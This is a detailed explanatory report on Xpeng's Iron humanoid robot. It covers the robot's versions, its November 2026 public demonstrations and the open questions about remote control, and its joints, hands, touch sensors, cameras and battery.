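# Xpeng's Iron Humanoid Robot: The November 2026 Unveiling and the Plans for Mass Production and Home Use

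## What is Iron, and why is a car maker building it?

Iron is a humanoid robot that the Chinese electric-car maker Xpeng designs and builds. On 25 November 2026, at its annual AI Day in Guangzhou, its home city in southern China, Xpeng presented the version it intends to mass-produce. This robot is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), which covers the talk that He Xiaopeng, Xpeng's chairman and chief executive, gave that day. Under his timetable, hardware production starts in January 2027. Xpeng plans to try Iron as a sales assistant in its own shops early that year, according to *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Home use is a more distant aim. When XPENG (2025) announced the previous version, it predicted that humanoid robots, flying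 cars and robotaxis (driverless taxis) would "enter millions of households".

Before the November 2026 event, Xpeng had presented a robot called Iron on stage in November 2024 and a heavily redesigned version in November 2025. The three machines differ in size and number of joints, so this report calls them 2024 Iron, 2025 Iron and production Iron. Nearly all the figures come from Xpeng.

### The basic terms

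A humanoid robot has a head, a trunk, two arms and two legs in roughly human proportions. XPENG's stock-exchange filing *Discloseable Transaction and Connected Transaction in Relation to the Subscription* (2026) defines the company's robot business as general-purpose robots that perceive, navigate and handle the physical world "autonomously or adaptively", and it lists four-legged, wheeled and tracked machines beside humanoids. He Xiaopeng defended the human shape in KrASIA's *Xpeng's next chapter lies in physical AI, says CEO He Xiaopeng*, the English version of an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. His practical reasons are that the best training data for a robot comes from what humans do, and that people built most homes and factories to suit human bodies.

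A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. An elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and twists has three. Xpeng says the production Iron has 76, including three in the neck, nine in the hips and waist, and 21 in each hand, so the hands account for more than half the total. The count doesn't measure strength, speed or precision.

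An actuator is the motor, gearing and sensors that drive a joint. The motor turns fast but with little force, so the gears reduce the speed and increase the force. The sensors measure the joint's position so that the controller can correct it. Some joints have no actuator. The 2025 Iron's toes, for example, bent passively under the robot's weight, and He Xiaopeng credited them with its light step.

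The production Iron has three Turing chips, which Xpeng designed for both its cars and its robots. Together they have a peak speed of 2,250 TOPS (trillions of operations per second), the usual measure for AI chips. This figure is for low-precision arithmetic, and real programs reach only part of it.

Those chips run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. If a robot is asked for a cup on a table, the network produces commands for the arm and fingers, then uses new camera images to produce the next ones. In a car, the commands are for steering, acceleration and braking. Because the network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, a company can hope to reuse much of it in a different machine.

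Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. It matters whenever a company shows its robot at work, because a robot controlled by a hidden operator can look the same on video as one controlled by a capable neural network. XPENG's *More than $900 million raised* (2026), released in August, states that Iron can do complex tasks "autonomously and without remote control", but it includes no test results or success rates to support that statement.

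### The three versions

Xpeng unveiled the 2024 Iron on 6 November 2024 as the successor to an earlier humanoid, the PX5. It was 178 cm tall and weighed 70 kg. The company presented it as a factory worker. According to McKay's *XPENG Unveils Iron Humanoid Robot, Already Operational in EV Factory*, Xpeng said Iron was already working on the assembly line of the P7+, one of its electric cars.

Sources disagree on how many degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, this first Iron had. One reported figure is 62. McKay gave 200, as did XPENG (2025) in an April 2025 release that also listed 60 joints. The figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with that joint count, because even if all 60 were ball joints like a human shoulder, each turning about three axes, the total would be only 180. A total of 62 fits the joint count much better and is in line with the figures for later versions.

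Xpeng unveiled the 2025 Iron on 5 November 2025, when it walked across the stage like a fashion model. The robot had 82 degrees of freedom, a humanlike spine and soft skin over its whole body. Xpeng had also changed its plans for Iron, which would now work first in commercial premises as a tour guide and shopping assistant, although the steelmaker Baosteel also agreed to try it for industrial inspection.

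The production Iron is shorter than the first version and has somewhat fewer degrees of freedom than the second. Its main figures were public well before the November 2026 event. In August, XPENG published the count of 76 degrees of freedom, with 21 in each hand, but gave no reason for the reduction. Fewer driven joints generally make a robot cheaper to build and leave less to break, which would suit a production model. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports that an Iron walked off the company's new assembly line at the line's opening on 8 September, eleven weeks before AI Day.

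| Version | Presented | Height and weight | Degrees of freedom, whole body | Degrees of freedom, each hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Iron | 6 November 2024 | 178 cm, 70 kg | 62 (200 in Xpeng's April 2025 release) | 15 |
| 2025 Iron | 5 November 2025 | not in the launch release | 82 | 22 |
| Production Iron | 25 November 2026 | 170 cm, 62 kg | 76 | 21 |

### From cars to "physical AI"

Xpeng was founded in 2014 and is listed in New York and Hong Kong. It is still a car business. XPENG (2026) reported 2025 deliveries of 429,445 vehicles, more than twice as many as the year before, and revenue of RMB 76.72 billion. The company made its first quarterly net profit, RMB 0.38 billion, in the last quarter of 2025, before Iron was on sale.

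Xpeng has changed how it describes itself. At the 2025 AI Day, He Xiaopeng announced that Xpeng was "a global embodied intelligence company" working in physical AI, the industry's name for AI that controls machines such as cars and robots. In his view, large models will be the operating system of such machines, and the car is only one of the machines that can run them. Xpeng still called itself an "AI mobility" company in its March 2026 annual results, but by the August filing it was using "a leading global Physical AI company".

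On 1 April 2026, the company changed its Chinese name from Xpeng Motors to Xpeng Group. Its English name, XPeng Inc., stayed the same, and the change did not affect operations, according to Internet Info Agency's *XPeng to Rebrand as "XPeng Group" Effective April 1, 2026* (2026). A few days later, He Xiaopeng explained the change by arguing that over the next four or five years, Chinese car makers would need size just to compete, and innovation would decide which of them succeeded (Internet Info Agency, *XPeng Renames to XPeng Group, Pivots to Tech*, 2026).

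### What a robot can take from a car

Xpeng justifies building Iron by arguing that cars and robots both need chips, AI models, suppliers and quality control, which it already has. Some of these carry over to robots better than others.

Xpeng designed its Turing chip for cars, flying cars and robots, so sales of hundreds of thousands of cars a year can help pay for a part that a robot start-up would have to buy or develop on its own.

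Some of the software carries over from cars to robots. When 36Kr asked how much the two have in common, He Xiaopeng said he had no exact figure, but named perception, the main control computers and "about 70% of the AI software". He did not explain what the 70% measures. In *李斌、何小鹏羊城隔空“对话*, written for the Chinese financial newswire Cailianshe, 徐 (2026) reported that the company used its 2026 AI Day to describe one infrastructure for both products. Cars and robots share computing power, data systems and experience with control and safety, and each then develops special abilities for its own body and tasks. The robot needs many such abilities. A driving system has to choose a path and a speed and avoid contact, while Iron has to coordinate dozens of joints, balance on two feet and take hold of objects.

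Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026) argues at length that Xpeng's supply chain, precision manufacturing and quality standards can be transferred directly to humanoids. Most humanoid makers still build in small batches and do much of the assembly by hand. Xpeng says that it automated more than 80 percent of the core processes on its robot line and took quality-control practices from the car industry. According to He Xiaopeng, nearly 10,000 hardware, software and production staff from the car division also support the robot's development.

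Xpeng's own statements weaken the argument when it comes to parts. In its November 2025 release, the company described the humanoid field as lacking a mature supply chain. He Xiaopeng told 36Kr that joints and synthetic skin have no counterpart in a car, and at the opening of the assembly line he said the company had built it from scratch. A car maker knows how to test a supplier's part and trace a fault back through a factory, but it may still have to find a supplier for an actuator small enough to fit a human-sized finger, or make the actuator itself.

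### The threat to car makers, and the difficulty of robots

He Xiaopeng also has a defensive reason for building robots. At the 2026 AI Day, he argued that companies that have mastered robotics as a whole will probably be the greatest future threat to car makers, ahead of software firms, phone makers and other car makers. He said that once these companies succeed with robots, they will "turn around and compete with automakers". He therefore gives cars and robots equal standing within Xpeng.

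This is based on his forecast that robots will become a larger industry than cars. In the 36Kr interview, he put the world car market at about US$10 trillion and 90 million vehicles a year, and thought robots could reach US$20 trillion in 10 to 20 years. The first figure is about US$111,000 per vehicle, so it must cover far more than new car sales. He offered no calculation for the second. He also has money at stake, since a company he owns agreed in August 2026 to buy US$80 million of shares in Xpeng's robot subsidiary.

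Nio, a rival Chinese electric-car maker, has drawn a different conclusion from the same technology. Its chairman, Li Bin, spoke in Guangzhou on the same day as He Xiaopeng. 徐 reported that Li called the smart electric car the most valuable field of physical AI and said Nio's priority was using AI within the company, in research, logistics and customer service. If Li is right, a car maker can profit from AI without building a humanoid.

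Two months before AI Day, He Xiaopeng said that humanoid robots are about 20 times harder to develop than cars, according to *XPeng признала* (Jin, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT that cites the Chinese site Mydrivers. He Xiaopeng said that Xpeng had been working on robots for about eight years, and had long held back from showing them mainly because it could not yet mass-produce them. In 2025 he had said that a few dozen steps across a stage had taken the team seven years.

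"Twenty times" is an impression, with no stated unit of difficulty. If robots are that much harder than cars, a company that masters them should find cars comparatively easy, which supports the warning about new competitors. But experience with cars would then cover only a small part of the problem, and Xpeng's head start over firms that make only robots would be smaller than the talk of shared technology suggests.

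### He Xiaopeng takes charge

On 10 June 2026 Xpeng announced that He Xiaopeng would run the robot business himself. Gasgoo reported that he had already spent one day a week on it over the previous year. In an internal memo he compared the moment to the eve of the launch of Xpeng's G3 electric car eight years earlier. His direct control was meant to break down barriers between departments and speed up the move to mass production. He thought the direction was clear but that execution and profitability were still difficult. Gasgoo also warned that robots would further strain the group's finances when its car business was only beginning to earn money, in the middle of a price war.

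The August filing complicates the plan to share everything between cars and robots. Xpeng agreed to bring outside investors into its robot subsidiary, Dogotix, while keeping control of it. Within 18 months of the investors' first purchase of shares, Xpeng is to move the staff, assets and intellectual property that belong mainly to robotics into Dogotix, so that the subsidiary can run its business independently. The filing's definition of that business excludes cars, robotaxis and integrated circuits, so the Turing chip presumably stays with Xpeng. Xpeng expects the two companies to keep sharing research, but they will have different shareholders, who may not always agree on what one company should charge the other for a chip or a borrowed engineer.

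## What did Xpeng show in November 2026, and what do the demonstrations prove?

Xpeng showed the production Iron to the public at its AI Day on 25 November 2026 and at the Guangzhou Auto Show, which opened on 27 November. The robots walked and talked in front of crowds at both events. Xpeng also said that nobody was controlling the robots at AI Day, but the only evidence for this is the company's own statement.

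### AI Day, 25 November

The AI Day's theme was "Origin", according to 王 (2026) in *2026小鹏科技日启幕*, a report for Xinhua's financial news service. Modern Robotics' *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026) reports that seven Irons appeared. One walked on, gave a speech in Chinese and English, chatted with He Xiaopeng and walked back to its charging spot.

Reports are less clear about the venue. Губайловский, in *Компания XPENG показала серийную версию робота-гуманоида IRON с 1500 датчиками осязания*, an article on the Russian site TechInsider, places the event at South China University of Technology, where He Xiaopeng studied, but relies on another website for this. Xinhua and Modern Robotics name only the city. The university is the likelier venue, though it could easily be confused with Xpeng Science Park, which hosted the 2025 AI Day, according to CGTN's *Chinese EV maker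 XPENG unveils Next-Gen IRON humanoid at its AI Day* (2025). The venue has little bearing on the robot's abilities, since Xpeng could have rehearsed in either place.

Iron opened its speech with a joke, according to *小鹏机器人IRON可对话，能中英文演讲* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. The robot said it was a little nervous on its first stage in front of more than 2,000 people, but that nobody could tell because it had no blushing function yet. Asked by the audience whether it or He Xiaopeng was smarter, Iron called him the master who had designed the machine and itself the one that carries out the work, and added that each had its own strengths. A foreign journalist asked in English where in the UK it would most like to travel.

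He Xiaopeng then asked Iron what colour his clothes were, the only reported question that day that seemed to require sight. The Chinese news site Phoenix published two accounts of the answer about twenty minutes apart. The later one, 凤凰网科技's *小鹏IRON无需人工遥控完成随机问答* (2026), reports that the robot identified the colour with its vision system. The earlier article quotes Iron calling the outfit "professional and appropriate", without naming a colour. That description would fit almost anything a chief executive wears on stage, so it doesn't show that the robot saw the clothes. Iron may also have named the colour, and an uncut recording would show whether it did.

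### The auto show, 27 November

Two days later, eight Irons were at Xpeng's stand in hall 17.2 of the auto show. They greeted visitors, guided them around and explained the cars throughout opening hours, according to 爱范儿's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026), which reads like a company announcement. Iron also spoke at Xpeng's press conference. 凤凰网科技's *IRON不只会走猫步，现在还替何小鹏讲发布会* (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng called this its first job.

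Visitors to the Guangzhou auto show could interact with Iron more freely than the audience at the AI Day. They could ask it to compare car models or help them choose one, and could hold up their own objects for it to recognise, according to the Guangzhou daily 南方都市报 (2026), in *人形机器人成小鹏汽车广州车展“主角”*. They could also shake its hand, bump fists or ask its opinion of their clothes. He Xiaopeng told the newspaper that he had brought the robots mainly to test and refine them in a real environment, and to get his developers out of the laboratory. The newspaper added that the appearance was not a commercial launch.

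On the first day, He Xiaopeng also led three of the robots through the show to the stand of Xiaomi, a competitor. 南方都市报 reports that they followed him without a pre-made map and avoided people and obstacles. At the stand, a Xiaomi vice-president, Li Xiaoshuang, held up a box and asked what was in it, and Iron recognised the popcorn.

This is better evidence than the walk on stage, because Xpeng could not control who stepped in front of the robots in a public hall. It is still a limited test of navigation, because the robot has to keep a person in view and avoid collisions, but that person chooses the route, usually one with room to walk. A robot working as a shop assistant would have to find its own way when leading a customer to a particular car.

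The least polished account is a visitor's pseudonymous post on the Chinese portal Sina, *广州车展小鹏IRON排队互动秩序井然* (38号工位, 2026). The visitor couldn't reach Iron through the crowd at the AI Day but did at the auto show, where people queued and spoke to the robot one at a time. The visitor writes that Iron did "much better" this way than when a group stood around it talking at once. The visitor is enthusiastic about Iron, which makes the reported weakness more credible, but doesn't describe what went wrong in the crowd. Several people talking at once is a well-known difficulty for speech recognition, and it will also happen in a busy car showroom.

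### What people saw and what they had to take on trust

| Demonstration | What people present could see | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at the AI Day | Iron walked on stage and later back to its charging spot | That nobody steered it or started each movement |
| Speech | It spoke in Chinese and English | How much of the text people had written |
| Audience questions | It gave replies that fitted the questions | That its own software produced them |
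| Visit to Xiaomi's stand | Three robots followed He Xiaopeng through the show | That they had no prepared map and no remote help |
| Work at Xpeng's stand | Robots greeted visitors and talked about cars | That no operator stepped in during the day |

Xpeng said the exchanges at the AI Day were neither recorded in advance nor carried out by remote control, 凤凰网科技 reports. Some coverage presented this claim as fact. The summary of the site's earlier article attributes the absence of remote control to Xpeng, but the article itself states it as fact. Modern Robotics was more careful and called it Xpeng's claim "rather than something outsiders could check".

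### Remote control

A teleoperated robot may still do some things by itself. An operator can move its arms with a motion-capture suit while software keeps it balanced, or press a button to start a prepared gesture. Someone can also listen through the robot's microphones and answer through its loudspeaker, so a robot that walks by itself may still depend on a person for conversation.

For example, at Tesla's "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on 10 October 2024, Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Many viewers thought the robots were autonomous. Four days later, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Tesla employees had remotely overseen many of the interactions with guests. The robots had used their own AI to walk. In a video from the event, one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

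This case shows that guests at close range can't reliably tell a capable robot from one controlled by a capable person. It doesn't show that Xpeng did the same. A good answer to an unexpected question helps rule out a prepared script, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a hidden operator watching through the robot's cameras could easily recognise popcorn or the colour of a jacket.

A better test is to cut the connection. According to 爱范儿, Xpeng says Iron's three chips can run its large models and whole-body control on the robot itself. If so, an independent engineer could disable the robot's Wi-Fi and mobile connections, or put it in a room that blocks radio signals, and then repeat the walk and the questions with no way for a remote operator to control it. 爱范儿 also mentions that Iron uses an internet connection along with its local memory, so it might do somewhat worse offline, and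 the tester should choose questions that don't need online information. If the robot must stay connected, outsiders could instead record all its network traffic and watch the control room.

Visitors with no access to the hardware can still gather weaker evidence. Xpeng advertises conversation in more than ten languages. If a robot switched promptly among several of them at a visitor's choice, one operator would find that harder to imitate, although an operator with translation software might manage. The number of robots also matters, because one operator per robot is affordable for eight robots at a trade show but would become expensive for hundreds of robots in shops every day.

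In 2025, some viewers suspected that there was a person inside Iron, so Xpeng cut open its leg. That ruled out a person in a costume, but not remote control. Губайловский notes that the 2026 audience was less suspicious, even though Xpeng now had more to prove. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026) describes a shift in development since the 2025 catwalk, from walking to the abilities that a real job requires. Spectators can judge how well Iron walks by watching it, but they can't tell whether its answers come from its own software or a remote operator.

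Xpeng's claim is plausible, at least for the conversation. By late 2026, software that could talk about what a camera sees was common, and a company with Xpeng's resources had little need to have a hidden person chat about cars. For the same reason, the conversation is weak evidence that Iron can do physical work. The accounts of the two events mention handshakes, high fives and fist bumps, but no lifting or carrying.

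### Rehearsed routes and scripted answers

Even without an operator, a demonstration can make a robot look more adaptable than it is. Engineers can map the stage, choose the path and have the robot practise it until it works. The robot still has to balance by correcting every step, but the performance is little evidence of how it would manage on an unfamiliar floor. To rule out a rehearsed route, someone from outside the company would need to choose the starting point and destination, and put an obstacle in the way after the robot had set off. The visit to Xiaomi's stand, with He Xiaopeng as the guide, came closest to such a test.

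Speech can be prepared in the same way. Iron's opening joke depended on the size of the audience and a pause for laughter, so people at Xpeng probably wrote it or at least approved it. That isn't deceptive, since human executives also read prepared speeches. Iron's answers matter more, but a company can prepare for those too. It can give friendly guests their questions in advance, or prepare the software for questions anyone would expect, which surely include whether Iron is smarter than its boss.

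A tester can rule out a scripted answer by asking about something that did not exist when the company prepared the robot. For example, a journalist could write a four-digit number on a card, hold it up and ask for the sum of its digits. A correct answer would show that either the robot or a remote person or system could see the card and reason about it. Turning off the robot's radio links would rule out remote help. Visitors to the auto show ran an informal version of this test with objects they had brought, and the results would be stronger evidence if someone had recorded how many Iron identified correctly and incorrectly.

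### Selected takes and unreported failures

Editing is a problem mainly for people who did not attend a demonstration. A company can film a task twenty times and publish the one success, and a spectator's clip of a live event may also leave out a long pause or a wrong answer. This is a greater concern for the video of household tasks that Xpeng released the day before its AI Day than for the stage appearance. A continuous recording with a visible clock would rule out cuts, and it should show the whole robot and its surroundings. To rule out earlier failed attempts as well, the company would have to announce the test beforehand and let outsiders watch every attempt.

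The largest gap in the evidence from November is the lack of data on failures. Xpeng did not publish how often Iron misheard a question, stopped unexpectedly or needed help from staff during the show. Visitors also could not tell how long a given robot had been working. With seven or eight robots on hand, a company can put its most reliable one on stage and replace any that develops a fault.

Two successful stage appearances are weak evidence that the robot rarely fails. If attempts are independent, a robot that fails half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an observer would need to see about 300 successes in a row, because a robot with a 1% failure rate has only about a 5% chance of such a run. Attempts are rarely fully independent, so an evaluator should also vary the place, the people and the individual robot.

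Judging Iron in a shop requires different measures from judging it on stage, because shop staff can help the robot without ruining a show. The useful figures would be how many hours Iron works, how many customers it serves and how often a person has to step in, on the spot or remotely. Xpeng's planned trial in its own shops in early 2027 could supply all three. An outside observer would have to keep the count, or at least have access to the full logs, because Xpeng will be both the robot's maker and its user.

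## How is Iron's body built, and what can it physically do?

Iron has a metal skeleton, electric motors in its joints, and padding and skin over its whole body. It is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, about the build of a slim adult. The fullest description is in *小鹏最新人形机器人来了！今年研发花了30亿，明年1月量产* (2026), a report on the AI Day by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. As of 5 December, Modern Robotics had seen no independent tests of Xpeng's figures.

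### Skeleton and joints

The skeleton combines high-strength steel with a magnesium-aluminium alloy. Such alloys weigh a quarter to a third as much as the same volume of steel, but they are weaker. Engineers therefore tend to keep steel for small parts under heavy load, such as shafts, and use light alloys for bulkier parts, such as the frame of a thigh. 智东西 doesn't report where Xpeng used each metal. Low weight matters in a walking robot because a heavier leg needs a stronger motor and a bigger battery, which add further weight.

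Actuators move the robot, and the "flexible muscles" that Xpeng advertises are only padding under the skin, softer in some places than in others.

In an electric joint, a controller compares the measured angle with the target angle, calculates the turning force (torque) needed to close the gap, and sends the motor a matching current. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times a second. With a 100:1 gearbox, a motor that gives 0.5 newton-metres (Nm) at 3,000 turns a minute could give up to 50 Nm at 30 turns a minute, minus friction losses in the gears.

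Controlling only a joint's angle is risky for a robot that touches people and fragile things. If the hand meets a table sooner than expected, a controller that tracks only the target angle will keep pushing harder to reach it. A force-controlled joint also measures torque, so it can give way. Xpeng developed a force-controlled module for Iron's arms that is smaller than a cola can and, according to 智东西, senses torques below 0.03 Nm. A 10-gram object produces about that much torque when held 30 cm from the joint, roughly the distance from elbow to palm.

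Detecting such a light touch is harder in practice. If the forearm and hand together weigh 1.5 kg, with their centre of mass 15 cm from the elbow, they put about 2.2 Nm on that joint when the forearm is level. The software has to subtract this load to within about 1.5% to detect a 10-gram contact.

Iron's waist and hip joints help it walk more like a person. Many humanoids shuffle or take small stamping steps, partly because they have no waist, according to 快科技's *小鹏IRON人形机器人配备1:1灵巧手* (2026). A person swings the hip forward with the leg, which lengthens the step, and turns at the waist before the feet follow. Iron's joints allow both movements, and also let it bend over, sit down and stand up.

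Xpeng says Iron can climb stairs, handle slopes, and walk on carpet, tiles and fairly smooth floors in special rubber-soled shoes. 智东西 reports that Iron's footsteps on stage were about 52 decibels, around as loud as a quiet office. However, the detailed accounts of the launch by 智东西, 凤凰网科技 and Gasgoo don't give Iron's walking speed, its maximum step height or how much it can lift or carry. The missing lifting figure matters most for physical work, since a robot that can bend down to a box may still be too weak to pick it up.

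### Where the 76 degrees of freedom are

Xpeng's figures for the neck, the waist and hips, and the two hands add up to 54 degrees of freedom, which leaves 22 for the arms and the legs below the hip, or 11 on each side. The split in the right-hand column below is an inference from human anatomy, not Xpeng's own breakdown.

| Part | Xpeng's figure | A split that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 3 | Nodding, turning, tilting |
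| Waist and hips | 9 | Waist 3, each hip 3 |
| Arms | not given | 7 each: shoulder 3, elbow 1, forearm rotation 1, wrist 2 |
| Legs below the hip | not given | 4 each: knee 1, ankle 2, toes 1 |
| Hands | 21 each | Four fingers with 4 each, thumb 5 |
| Whole body | 76 | 3 + 9 + 14 + 8 + 42 |

At least one other split fits equally well. If Iron's shoulders can also shrug, each arm has eight degrees of freedom and each lower leg three, with none for the toes. The toes are the most doubtful entry because the 2025 Iron's toes bent passively, and some engineers count only motor-driven joints.

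Such counts are hard to compare, partly because no single rule determines what to include. A company can count passive joints, or count two finger joints separately even if one motor bends both. A flexible spine is even harder to count because it can bend anywhere along its length. The implausible figure of 200 for the 2024 Iron may come from this kind of generous counting.

Hands also distort comparisons between companies. 智东西 reports that Iron's 76 degrees of freedom are more than twice the industry average, but 42 of them are in the hands, leaving 34 for the rest of the body. A humanoid with simple grippers will have a much lower total, even if its arms and legs move just as freely.

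Excluding the hands, the 2024 Iron had 32 degrees of freedom (if the total of 62 is right), the 2025 Iron had 38 and the production Iron has 34. So of the six degrees of freedom that Xpeng removed in the last redesign, four were in the rest of the body and two were in the hands.

Each hand now has 21 degrees of freedom, down from 22 in the 2025 version, but it isn't necessarily less capable. Gu Jie, an Xpeng vice-president, told an industry conference in October 2026 that all 21 are active, meaning motor-driven, according to 邓浩's article *小鹏汽车顾捷* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported the 2025 figure without saying how many were active. If at least two were passive, the new hand has more active degrees of freedom than the old one.

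### Why the hands are the hardest part

Iron's hands are about the size of a man's. He Xiaopeng says they copy the human hand so closely because people design tools for human hands, and a robot needs hands of the same shape and agility to use those tools.

That size causes most of the difficulty. Halving a motor's length and width cuts its volume to an eighth and its torque to roughly an eighth, or less. A fingertip 8 cm from the knuckle needs 0.8 Nm of torque at that knuckle to press with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A motor about a centimetre across might supply 0.004 Nm, so it would need a gearbox of at least 200:1 that also fits in the hand.

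Designers can put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables that work like human tendons. But cables stretch and wear, and they have to pass through a moving wrist. Small motors in the hand avoid the long cables, but they are weaker and leave little room for wiring, touch sensors and cooling.

Gu Jie described the problem as a conflict between human proportions, grip strength, fingertip precision and durability. He said the hand's gearing is more than 90% efficient at its best. High efficiency reduces waste heat in a very small space and usually makes an outside push easier to detect through the gears.

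Xpeng has also run a complete hand through an endurance test of one million cycles. A robot that grasped something every ten seconds for eight hours a day would reach a million grasps in just under a year, while one working as a shop assistant and shaking 500 hands a day would take about five and a half years. 凤凰网科技 reports more than ten million tests for key parts such as the legs and hands. Both figures could be correct if the higher one refers to individual components and the lower one to the assembled hand.

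Hands are also expensive. In *具身智能泡沫褪去，车企“造人”要过三道生死关*, an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, 杨杰 (2026) cites industry data that put hands at about 25% of a humanoid's hardware cost and joint modules at about 50%. The industry hasn't settled on one hand design, and workers have to assemble many of the small parts manually. 杨杰 argues that Xpeng chose shop work first largely to avoid wearing out the hands, since a shop guide mostly walks, talks and makes simple gestures. The difference between 500 handshakes and nearly 3,000 grasps a day supports this.

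Xpeng says the hand can perform 33 kinds of operation, and 凤凰网科技 lists pinching, turning, twisting, pushing, inserting and fastening among them. According to 快科技, Iron can already pick up crisps, take out eggs, spin a pen and write. The site also says Iron could put together a Rubik's cube in the AI Day demonstration, but it doesn't make clear whether a robot did this live or in a film, or how far it got. Picking up a crisp is a good test of gentle force, and 
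a cube is a good test of moving an object within the fingers, but the launch coverage gives no success rate for either.

He Xiaopeng said that the hands' abilities were still at an early stage and that Iron couldn't yet use very many tools. This is a significant gap, because he had justified Iron's complicated hands by its need to use tools. According to Gasgoo, he said "It certainly won't be a perfect employee" and recommended it for stable, repetitive tasks.

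The palms are also heated to between 25 and 40°C. 快科技 describes several heat sources, two air ducts and a controller that keeps the surface temperature steady. He Xiaopeng wants people to be willing to hold the robot's hand, and a cold hand would put them off.

### How Iron feels what it touches

Cameras are poor at measuring grip because the fingers hide the point of contact. A robot holding an egg needs to sense how hard it is pressing and whether the egg is starting to slip.

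If two fingers hold an object from either side, each has to press with a force of at least W/(2μ), where W is the object's weight and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip each other. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. With a coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons, but if the shell is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.25, the minimum doubles. Because the coefficient isn't known beforehand, the robot has to start gently and tighten its grip when it detects a slip, without breaking the shell.

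Most touch sensors turn a small deformation into an electrical signal. Some contain a material whose electrical resistance falls under pressure. Others have two conducting layers separated by a soft spacer, and pressing the layers closer together increases their capacitance (ability to store charge). A one-dimensional sensor measures only how hard something presses on it, while a three-dimensional sensor also measures sideways pull, which rises just before an object slips. The launch coverage mentions both types on Iron, but not how many points have each.

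Iron has more than 1,500 tactile sensing points. 快科技 reports 375 touch sensors in each hand. If each sensor counts as one point, the two hands contain about half of the total, leaving the other half to cover the arms, hips, legs and feet.

Xpeng says that touch sensing covers more than 80% of the "core areas" of these parts. Xpeng chose which areas to call core, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the body is covered. If Iron's surface area is similar to that of a person of the same height and weight, its arms, hips, legs and feet have a combined area of roughly 0.9 square metres. The 750 points spread over 80% of that area would be about 3 cm apart, or one per 10 square centimetres. That spacing is fine enough to detect a hand holding the robot's elbow, but too coarse to detect the edge of a sleeve.

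Fingertips need far more touch sensors. In 1979, the Swedish physiologists Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo estimated that a human fingertip has about 240 touch-sensitive nerve fibres per square centimetre, and that the whole hand has about 17,000. Robots can manage with fewer. In *3D-ViTac* (2024), Binghao Huang and colleagues fitted robot grippers with about 33 sensing units per square centimetre. Their robots handled fragile objects better with these sensors than with cameras alone.

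At that density, 375 sensors would cover about 11 square centimetres, just enough for the pads of five fingertips. Xpeng may have put most of the sensors there, which would be sensible, or spread them more thinly over the whole hand.

The claimed spatial resolution of "down to 1 mm" also needs careful interpretation. A grid with a point every millimetre has 100 points per square centimetre, so 375 points would cover less than one square centimetre on each finger. Xpeng could still reach 1 mm with fewer points by comparing the signal strengths of neighbouring points to estimate where a contact lies between them. This works well for locating a single contact, but it wouldn't let the robot distinguish two thin edges 1 mm apart.

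Reports differ on how much of this already works. 智东西 first writes that Iron can sense pressure, friction and sliding and adjust its grip, but later describes these abilities, along with sensing impact and shifts in the centre of gravity, as still in development. The later description is probably more accurate, because in early December He Xiaopeng named touch perception as the main remaining technical challenge, according to Modern Robotics. Besides installing the sensors, this requires software that learns to interpret 1,500 changing signals while the robot is moving.

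### What "720-degree" perception means

Xpeng says Iron has "720-degree" panoramic perception. The term is common in Chinese for panoramic pictures that show everything around the camera, including above and below it. It adds 360 degrees of horizontal view to 360 degrees of vertical view, which counts the same directions twice, because a full horizontal circle and 180 degrees from straight down to straight up already cover everything. Xpeng used the same figure for the 2024 Iron's vision system in April 2025, so it doesn't indicate an improvement.

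Iron's sensing hardware is modest. *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (Adorno, 2026) lists four cameras, one ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones. Two of the cameras sit side by side, and Iron uses the difference between their images to measure depth and find the edges and height of steps. A rear camera and the ultrasonic sensor detect people and obstacles behind the robot. The sensor sends out a pulse of sound and measures distance by how long the echo takes to return, which is about 6 milliseconds for an object a metre away.

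If two of the four cameras face forward as a pair, the four point in at most three directions, and each lens would need a horizontal view of at least 120 degrees to cover the full circle around the robot. Wide lenses can do this, but the robot's arms and body will still block part of the view. Outsiders would need the position and angle of each lens to work out the blind spots.

The microphones locate a speaker from small differences in when the sound reaches each one, and 智东西 reports that the robot can converse from up to about 5 metres away. Changing any of this hardware late in development is disruptive. 杨杰 reports He Xiaopeng as saying that even a small adjustment to the head camera's field of view affects all the settings for shaking hands, bending over and moving the hands.

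### Battery and working hours

An ordinary lithium-ion battery stores and releases energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes through a liquid. A solid-state battery replaces the liquid with a solid, which can allow electrodes that store more energy for their weight. According to 凤凰网科技, Iron's battery stores more than 300 watt-hours per kilogram, 30% more than a conventional lithium battery. That implies about 230 watt-hours per kilogram for the conventional battery.

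Xpeng developed the battery specially for the robot's narrow body and had begun making it in small batches by late October, according to *小鹏机器人固态电池小批量量产* (驾座上的老麦, 2026), a pseudonymous Sina post about Gu Jie's conference speech. It is less clear whether the battery is fully solid. TechNode reported in 2025 that Iron had a "full-solid-state" battery, but the 2026 accounts say only "solid-state", a term that some manufacturers also use for cells that contain a little liquid.

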